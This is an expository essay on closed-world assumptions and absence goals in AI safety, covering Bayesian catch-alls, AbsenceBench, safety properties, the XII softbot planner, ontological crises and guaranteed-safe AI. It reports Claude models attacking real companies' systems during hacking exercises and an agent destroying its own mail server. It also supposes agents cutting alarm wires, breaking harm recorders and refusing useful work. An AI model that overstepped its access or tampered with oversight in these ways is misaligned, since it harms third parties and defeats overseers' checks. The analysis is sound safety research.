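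If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the careless kitchen is now 3.2 million times as probable as the careful one. An inspector who assumes that one of the two is true will be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But five positive results were very unlikely under both hypotheses, so the inspector begins to suspect a third explanation, that the test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result.

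A Bayesian can leave room for such surprises with a catch-all hypothesis, which states that none of the listed hypotheses is true. To update its probability, the inspector needs to know how probable five positive results would be if the catch-all were true. That probability has no definite value, because the catch-all covers every explanation that nobody has thought of, including some that make five positive results certain and others that make them impossible.

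The conclusion depends heavily on the missing number x, the probability of five positive results if the catch-all is true. Suppose the catch-all starts with a probability of only 1%. If x is 0, the inspector should still be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. If x is 0.01, the probability of a careless kitchen is about 61%, and if x is 1, it is less than 2%. A small, reasonable doubt about whether the list of hypotheses is complete can therefore overturn a near-certainty, and the inspector can't tell from the evidence whether it should.

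Wenmackers and Romeijn respond by leaving the catch-all's prior probability and its value of x unspecified. The inspector can still compare the listed hypotheses with each other, since the unknown quantities cancel out, and the careless kitchen remains 3.2 million times as probable as the careful one. But the inspector can't calculate how probable either of them is overall. When someone proposes that the strips were contaminated, that hypothesis gets part of the catch-all's probability and an x of 1. If all three listed hypotheses start out equally probable, contamination is now about 3,000 times as probable as a careless kitchen. The old test results support the new hypothesis even though the inspector collected them before thinking of it.

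Under certain conditions, a standard Bayesian reasoner whose list of hypotheses includes the true one is guaranteed to converge on it eventually. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses this guarantee, and proposes a revised version that keeps a form of it. Convergence might be hard to preserve because a reasoner who may add hypotheses after seeing the data can always add one that fits the data perfectly.

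The standard approach gives the catch-all a probability of zero, which amounts to saying "one of these hypotheses is true, and that's all". The rule of three can also depend on such a clause. A factory that gets 300 clean results may have excellent bolts, or it may have a testing machine that never reports a crack. The 1% limit holds only if someone has ruled out the broken machine, for example by testing a bolt known to be cracked.

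### Closure in learned models

In a database or a BLOG model, someone has written down what the system treats as complete, so others can read the assumption and object to it. A model learned from data may rely on similar assumptions that nobody has written down.

Markov logic networks, for example, consist of general rules, each with a weight that a program can learn from data. *Unifying Logic and Probability* reports that weights learned with one number of objects don't carry over to situations with a different number, and that adding irrelevant objects can change a prediction by any amount.

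The effect appears even with a single rule, "if it is raining, this person has an umbrella". Suppose the rule's weight makes a possible world count three times as much for each person who satisfies the rule. With no people in the model, the probability of rain is 50%. Adding one person about whom nothing is known reduces it to 40%, and adding ten reduces it to less than 2%. Everyone satisfies the rule automatically on a dry day, so each extra person makes dry worlds count for more relative to rainy ones. The prediction therefore depends on an accurate count of people who have nothing to do with the weather. BLOG avoids the problem by modelling which objects exist separately from what they are like.

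The term "world model" usually refers to a neural network trained to predict what happens next from past observations and actions. Its design can impose closure. Some of these networks represent a scene with a fixed number of slots, each meant for one object, and must merge or omit some objects when a scene contains more objects than slots. Training can have a similar effect. A network whose training data includes no locked doors may predict that every door will open, although the data includes no statement that all doors are unlocked.

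Language models are open in one respect, because they normally give every possible next piece of text a probability above zero. So, like an open-world probabilistic database, a language model doesn't strictly exclude an unlisted flight from Vancouver to Paris. But nobody has chosen a λ for the model. And the probability it gives to a sentence saying the flight exists isn't the probability that the flight exists, since the training text may repeat false sentences and omit true ones.

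Razniewski and colleagues describe research from 2023 in which language models wrote that lions live in the ocean, yet answered "no" when asked whether they do. When asked for negative statements, models also produced sentences such as "a coffee table is not only used indoors", which contains "not" but doesn't rule out any use of the table.

### Noticing what is missing

A system may need to notice gaps before it can doubt that a list is complete. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple form of this ability by giving language models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its elements removed, then asking which ones were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. For the poems, the prompt presented the copy as a student's recitation and asked which lines the student had forgotten.

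Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, all from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average F1 score, 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code. These scores shouldn't be taken as a measure of the much more capable models of late 2026.

Fu and colleagues also inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and the code, and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find omissions. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because removing many lines often removes several in a row, which a model can copy out without interruption.

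They explain the main result by attention, the mechanism these models use to look up relevant parts of a text. Attention matches against text that is present, so a missing line leaves nothing to match. To test this, they put a marker wherever they had removed a line, and scores rose by an average of 35.7%. The result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because markers would make the task easier for any reader. Someone with a marked copy only has to look up each marked place in the original, instead of comparing the two texts line by line.

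The marker turns an absence into something present, somewhat as Jago's negative facts do. Real lists seldom contain such markers, and their readers seldom have the complete original. In AbsenceBench, the original serves as the ideal knowledge base Kⁱ, so a model can find the omissions by careful comparison. It could get a perfect score and still be unable to tell whether an airline's list of flights is complete.

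### "No internet access"

A system's instructions may also include a closure assumption that is false. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

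If the prompts had been accurate, the models could have reached only the simulated systems, so no real company could have been affected. The incidents can be read as cases of a false closure assumption, but that is this reference's interpretation. Anthropic attributes them to biased reasoning, in which the models favoured interpretations that let them continue, and to recklessness.

One finding fits the closure reading well. Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the evidence from the model's incident piece by piece, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps. A model sure that everything within reach is simulated would take a convincing website only as a sign of a good simulation.

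But a false assumption can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic replayed part of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which the model noted that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model kept acting outside the exercise about as often as before. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the task. In July, Anthropic had written that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that claim in September as too strong.

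Anthropic also had to establish that there were no further incidents. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found all four again and no others of similar severity. Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but four is a small number. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four.

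## Goals that require something to be absent

A presence goal, such as "get me a diamond", requires something to be present, while an absence goal, such as "make sure nobody comes to harm", requires something to be absent. By the preservation argument, adding things to a world can make an absence goal fail but not a presence goal. An agent that has a diamond still has one after it learns about another room, person or kind of thing, but an agent that has checked everyone it knows about may learn of one more person, who turns out to be hurt.

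Most requests require some things to be present and others to be absent. Someone who asks for a diamond usually also wants nobody else to lose one, and a request for "exactly one diamond" rules out a second.

### Safety properties

The goal "harm never occurs" also covers the future, which every record leaves out. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Programmers may need to prove both kinds.

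Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, where a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of runs. P is a safety property if, for every run σ that is not in P, there is a number i such that

no run that begins with the first i states of σ is in P.

Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, uses the term "bad prefix" for a finite record after which a claim is false however events continue. If a robot breaks someone's arm on Tuesday, the record through Tuesday is a bad prefix for "harm never occurs". A finite record can therefore refute this claim, but it can't confirm it while harm remains possible, because any harmless record could continue with a broken arm.

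If the goal has a time limit, such as no harm before Saturday, a record of the week can confirm that it was met once Friday ends. The limit is a that's-all clause about time only, so the record must still be complete in every other respect. An injury on Tuesday that nobody noticed would make the claim of no harm false.

A liveness property is one that can still come true after any finite beginning. "The agent will eventually have a diamond" is an example, provided that diamonds stay obtainable. No finite record can refute it, but getting a diamond confirms it. Some liveness properties can't be confirmed by a finite record either, such as that a program makes progress infinitely often. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a correct program never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and eventually stops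 (liveness).

Some harms don't fit the definition of a safety property because they don't occur at any particular moment. A patient who waits forever for treatment is harmed, but no finite record can show that the wait will be endless. To make this harm fit the definition, a hospital would have to set a deadline after which waiting counts as harm.

A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property that concerns only what the system does. The newsletter Computer Things makes this claim about all safety properties, but an idle robot doesn't satisfy "nobody comes to harm" if people beside it die in a fire.

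A programmer can prove a safety property without watching an endless run. In one of Lamport's examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out. The buffer holds at most b messages, and the producer must never add one when it is full. The number of messages in the buffer, n, starts at 0. The producer checks for room before adding a message, and the consumer checks for a message before taking one. The consumer may act between the producer's check and its next step, but it only removes messages, so there is still room. Every possible step therefore keeps n between 0 and b, and by induction n always stays in that range.

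"Every possible step" relies on the closure assumption that these two processes are the only ones using the buffer. Suppose there were a second producer and one free space. Both producers could check and find the space before either added a message, and the buffer could then end up with b + 1 messages. The proof would still be correct for the original program but wouldn't apply to this one.

### Knowing that one has seen every file

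Planning researchers met the same difficulty in goals with the word "all". "Make all the files in this folder read-only" is an absence goal, since it means the folder should contain no file that users can change. Classical planners replaced such a goal with a list of smaller ones, one for each file in their model. If the folder contained a file missing from the model, the planner would carry out every item on the list and still fail to achieve the goal.

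Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built a planner called XII that avoids assuming that its whole model is complete. They used it to control a "softbot", a software robot that issues commands on Unix computers. XII keeps two databases. The first contains facts, such as that paper.tex is in the folder /tex. The second records where the first is complete, using formulas such as

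LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)),

which means that if any file f is in /tex, the first database contains that fact. LCW stands for "local closed world". The formula is an instance of predicate closure, restricted to one folder.

If a file isn't listed in a folder, XII returns "no" when the second database implies that the folder's list is complete, and "unknown" otherwise. Completeness statements for a knowledge base work the same way.

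XII gains local closed-world information by acting. The Unix command "ls -a" lists every file in a folder, so after running it XII records both the files and the fact that there are no others. A file has only one word count, so counting the words of paper.tex once gives complete information about its length. Actions that change the world can also provide complete information. If XII deletes everything in a folder, it can record that the folder is empty without listing its contents.

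With the knowledge that its list of the files in /papers is complete, XII can replace the goal "print all the files in /papers" with a printing task for each file, and finishing those tasks will achieve the goal. Without that knowledge, XII makes acquiring it a goal. It runs "ls -a", plans to print each file it finds, and then carries out the plan.

XII can lose this knowledge in two ways. Suppose it knows the length of every file in /papers. If it compresses one of them, it no longer knows that file's length, which Golden and colleagues call information loss. If it moves a new file into the folder, it may not know that file's length, which they call domain growth. Moving a file out of the folder doesn't cause a loss, because XII still knows the lengths of all the remaining files. The preservation argument has the same asymmetry.

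When a planned step threatens knowledge that a later step needs, XII can reorder the steps or repair the damage. For example, it can measure the new file or, if it needs the lengths of only PostScript files, check that the new file isn't one.

In one set of tests, the softbot received 22 problems, 13 of them solvable. With local closed-world knowledge, it examined 420 plans and took 109 seconds of computing time. Without it, the softbot examined 3,707 plans, took 966 seconds and ran out of time on eight problems. Much of the extra work came from repeating observations, including 16 unnecessary folder listings in a typical search. The knowledge also helped with the unsolvable problems, because a planner needs information that a file doesn't exist before it can give up on finding it.

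XII can sometimes achieve a goal about all files without finding out what they are. Golden and colleagues have XII run "chmod g+r *" to let a group of users read every file in a folder. The star stands for the files in the folder, but in standard Unix shells it normally skips those whose names begin with a dot, although "ls -a" lists them. If XII's description of the command omits this exception, XII will count the goal as achieved while the skipped files remain unreadable, even if it knows exactly what is in the folder.

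XII also assumes that its information is correct and that nothing else changes the world undetected. If another user adds a file just after XII lists a folder, its record that the list is complete becomes false. The softbot relaxed this assumption by giving its beliefs expiry dates, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. Later work improved the reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, by Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, gives an efficient method that covers the earlier procedure and finds every conclusion that follows. The planning system in *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* can reason about a set of objects that is unknown or infinite. Both draw more conclusions from what an agent knows, but neither can establish that a list of a folder's files is complete if the agent has no information about that.

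### Forbidding harmful effects

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, applied planning methods to harm itself. Their example is a softbot that someone has told to free up disk space, and which does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They propose constraints of the form dont-disturb(C), which forbid the agent to make C false. To protect files without a backup, C is

"f is on tape or f is a file",

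for every f. Deleting a file makes the second half false, so the agent may do it only if the first half is true. If the file has no backup, the planner can make one first or refuse to include the deletion in its plan. These constraints take priority over orders, as Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics does when it forbids robots to harm people.

The constraint covers only the agent's own actions, and only instances of C that are true when the agent receives its orders, so it is much weaker than "no file ever disappears". If a file is already gone, the agent doesn't have to bring it back. A planner can check the constraint without a list of all files by comparing it with the effects of each action it considers.

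But this check needs a complete list of effects. Weld and Etzioni require each action's description to state every change the action makes, and they assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state. They end by asking how to weaken these assumptions.

In a case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an AI agent destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret it was keeping for someone who wasn't its owner. It overlooked that this would also stop its owner from using the server. The paper compares the mistake to the frame problem, the old difficulty of stating everything that an action changes and leaves unchanged. It also notes that the agent had milder options, such as asking the other person to change their password, so overlooking an effect wasn't its only error in reasoning.

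Asimov's law also forbids robots from letting people come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni point out that if constraints cover everyone's actions, an agent with incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. An absence goal with no limits can be expected to have this effect, since the agent could always look in one more place.

### Three ways to miss an absence goal

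Suppose a program runs a warehouse and has to release gas to kill insects without harming anyone. Its model lists three employees, Ann, Ben and Carla, and has predicates for being inside the building and being poisoned. The program plans to release the gas when its model shows that nobody is inside. The plan harms nobody in the model, but it can still go wrong because of something the model omits.

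Ben may be inside even if the door sensor didn't detect him. In that case, the model has a name for Ben and a word for being inside, but it doesn't include the fact that Ben is inside. Predicate closure fails because of this unlisted instance.

Or Dev, an unregistered visitor, may be asleep behind some boxes. The program could have perfect information about Ann, Ben and Carla and still poison Dev. Domain closure fails because Dev is unlisted.

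Even if the building is empty, the gas may leave a residue that causes lung disease years later. Vocabulary closure fails because the only harm the model represents is poisoning by gas, so it cannot represent the possibility of this disease.

These omissions call for different precautions. Calling Ben would reveal where he is, and a guard walking through the building might find Dev. Past searches can suggest how often such checks miss someone. But the guard could search the building many times without learning anything about lung disease. Before anyone can add it to the model, someone has to think of it or notice the illness in people who worked in similar buildings.

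None of the three omissions affects a presence goal such as "there is a parcel in the warehouse". The program can fail at this goal too, for example by mistaking an empty box for the parcel, but then its model contains a falsehood. With an absence goal, the program can be misled even if its model contains only truths.

The designers could set the weaker goal that Ann, Ben and Carla aren't poisoned. This is a local negative truth, so Dev's presence can't make it false. A program could confirm that it had met this goal without information about who else was in the building, but the goal would not protect Dev.

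### When the model's terms change

An agent that learns may replace its whole model, including the terms its designers used to state its goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and things in a model. In one example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic or clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer have a definite meaning.

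De Blanc's remedy is to translate states of the new model back into states of the old one. If U assigns values to old states and φ maps new states to old ones, then the value of a new state x is U(φ(x)). Since a new state may have no exact counterpart, φ assigns probabilities to old states. De Blanc chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can be used to reproduce the other's predictions as accurately as possible.

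In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four places, then discovers that there are five. The method maps each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one, so the agent still goes to the right end. The method also maps the second and fourth places in the new corridor to the second and third in the old one, and maps the new middle place to each of those two old places with a probability of about one half.

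This is a presence goal, and it survives the translation well. Suppose instead the goal is to never stand on the second place from the left, perhaps because the floor there is weak. The same map makes the second new place fully forbidden and the middle place about half forbidden. An agent that avoids any place with a penalty would stay off both, while one that weighs penalties against rewards might step on the middle place for a large enough reward. But the real floor there is either weak or sound, and the translation doesn't show which.

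The new model in that example redraws the old places, but a new model can also keep them and add a kind of fact. Suppose it has the same four places but also records whether each one is contaminated, and that contamination affects neither what the agent sees nor how it moves. The natural translation maps the contaminated and uncontaminated versions of a place to the same old place. This works for an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end. But if the goal was to avoid everything harmful, and the designers could list only the harms that the old model could represent, the translated goal gives contamination no weight, so the agent has no reason to avoid it even though the new model represents it.

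The temperature example shows that presence goals, as well as absence goals, are at risk if a new model changes the boundaries of the old kinds. The preservation argument doesn't apply in that case, because it assumes that old objects keep their properties when new ones appear.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and becomes too slow for large ones. Even for the corridor, it found several different solutions, and de Blanc reports the best of ten attempts. De Blanc also considers defining goals by what an agent perceives, since its senses can stay the same when its model changes, but raises the objections that designers care about the world and that an agent might manipulate its own signals. Defining absence goals this way would be especially risky, because an agent could easily satisfy "the alarm never sounds" by cutting the wire.

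### Guarantees from a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests can't provide enough assurance for powerful AI systems, because testers may miss a serious fault. They propose systems with three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

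Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. The model can be incomplete in other respects, and it may overestimate dangers as a precaution. But the requirement to cover all relevant effects is still a closure condition, and the verifier can't establish that the model meets it, because the verifier's proofs are about the model.

The cost of doubting this condition is easy to calculate. Suppose a proof shows that harm is impossible if the model covers every relevant effect, and that the probability of this closure condition is 0.95. Then

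P(harm) = 0.95 × P(harm | closure) + 0.05 × P(harm | no closure).

The proof makes the first term zero. Nobody has shown anything about the second, so the conditional probability in it could be as high as 1. The best guaranteed limit on the probability of harm is therefore 0.05.

A better proof can't reduce this limit. If the verifier had shown only that the probability of harm given closure is at most 0.01, the overall limit would be 0.0595. Tightening that bound to 0.0001 would lower the overall limit to about 0.0501, and a perfect proof would lower it to 0.05. AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs since 2024, but that progress reduces only the first term. Reducing the second requires better evidence for closure, or precautions that limit the damage when closure fails. If such precautions kept the probability of harm without closure at or below 0.2, the limit would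 fall to 0.01.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of error is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps, which is about 0.90 when ε is 0.0001 and n is 1,000. The formula suits errors that might arise afresh at each step, but a kind of harm missing from the model is missing at every step. It would also be missing from every copy of the model, so a thousand warehouses using the same software could all fail together.

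The specification can be incomplete as well as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition on which an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. For the warehouse, a model of outcomes that ignores lung disease would miss that harm. The model must also include the relevant alternatives. If gas is the only option in the model, no alternative has a better outcome, so the definition doesn't count even a poisoning as harm. Adding "use traps" to the model could make the same poisoning count as harm. "No harm occurred" therefore depends on a complete list of what could have been done as well as what happened.

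They also warn that a measure that tracks harm in normal situations may stop doing so when an AI optimises for it. Suppose the warehouse program considers 100 plans and correctly rejects 60 as poisonous. Of the remaining 40, ten use a gas that leaves the residue. A program choosing at random would have a one in four chance of picking a harmful plan. But if it chooses the cheapest plan, and those ten cost the least because the gas is crude, it is certain to pick one of them.

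### Is the world too complicated?

An obvious criticism is that nobody could build an accurate enough model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. A model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. An AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

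The third reply is a good one, because a regulator can challenge a written assumption such as "nobody is in the building except registered staff" much more easily than one buried in a trained network. But stating an assumption doesn't make it more probable. The first reply works for doubts that someone can express in the model, such as how often the door sensor fails. Doubts about unlisted kinds of harm raise the problem of the catch-all hypothesis, since nobody knows what to expect if some unknown possibility is real.

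The second reply overlooks the difference between presence and absence goals. An AI needs an accurate model of only one route to its goal to carry out a plan reliably, but the verifier needs a model of every route to harm to guarantee that the AI causes none. A contractor may be able to predict reliably that a bridge will stand without being able to predict how it will affect the fish. The existence of AIs that can plan well would therefore show less than Dalrymple and colleagues need.

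They could answer that the verifier needn't predict everything if it can restrict what the AI does. This seems right for some of their narrower examples, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, or chips that work only in permitted places. These goals also require something to be absent, but someone can list what that is. A synthesiser that rejects every sequence on a list still meets its specification if biologists later discover a new pathogen, though it might produce the new pathogen.

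At the far end of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale are specifications that hold in every possible world and so need no world model. A claim about a program's outputs, considered as pure mathematics, can be one of these, and it needs no that's-all clause because no addition to the world could make it false. "Nobody comes to harm" does need one, because an addition to the world could make it false. Even a program needs a physical computer, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

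They recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a trusted backup system if any appear. They also suggest approving an AI to operate for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or stop. The time limit makes the goal easier to check, for the same reason it did with safety properties. Monitoring would help with Dev if a motion sensor detected him, but not with the residue if every measurement the system takes matches the model's predictions.

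### Bounds from cautious theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of theories and uses the most worrying plausible one, instead of relying on a single world model. The paper compares this to a committee whose members all have different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If even the most pessimistic member thinks an action has at most a 1% chance of causing harm, then the true chance is at most 1%.

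The method drops theories that the evidence has made implausible, because treating every theory equally would be too cautious. It ranks the theories by their current probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays on the list. In that case, the highest prediction of harm from any theory on the list is at least as high as the true theory's prediction.

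Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and predict harm from some action with probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.8. The probability-weighted average is about 0.003, which may look acceptable. With α at 0.0005, all three theories stay and the limit is 0.8, so a cautious system would refuse to act. With α at 0.01, the third theory drops out and the limit falls to 0.01, which is far too low if the third theory is true.

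All of this requires the true theory to be on the list with a starting probability above zero, as Bengio and colleagues state. They add that if it isn't, their result about learning can be adapted when the data are independent samples from a fixed source, and the evidence will favour the listed theories that predict the data best. But those theories may be wrong about harm, because two theories could agree on every measurement taken in the warehouse while only one of them includes lung disease. If only the other is on the list, the committee can be unanimous that the gas is safe.

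The experiment tests caution under favourable conditions, because the true theory is on the list by construction. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards, and an explosion ends the game if a reward is too high. This imitates a conflict between profit and safety. There are 1,024 theories about the rewards, all equally probable at the start. To have 95% confidence that the true theory stays on the list, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the system rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as using the average prediction. So even when the list of theories is complete, securing the guarantee can leave the agent with little reward.

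A limit on the risk from each action also has to be very strict if the goal is that harm *never* occurs. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%.

They also consider a recorder that can fail. On one theory, H means that harm has occurred, and on another it means that the recorder has *registered* harm. While the recorder works, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data favours the first. If the recorder fails, the data favour the second, because they come from the recorder. An AI guided by the second theory could satisfy "no harm" by breaking the recorder.

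Bengio and colleagues solve this by keeping both theories on the list. With a small enough α, both will very likely stay there until the first failure. If tampering with the recorder also counts as harm under the first theory, the system can refuse any action that is likely, under that theory, to tamper with it. This protects against tampering before it has ever happened, but only against the kinds of tampering that the theory can predict.
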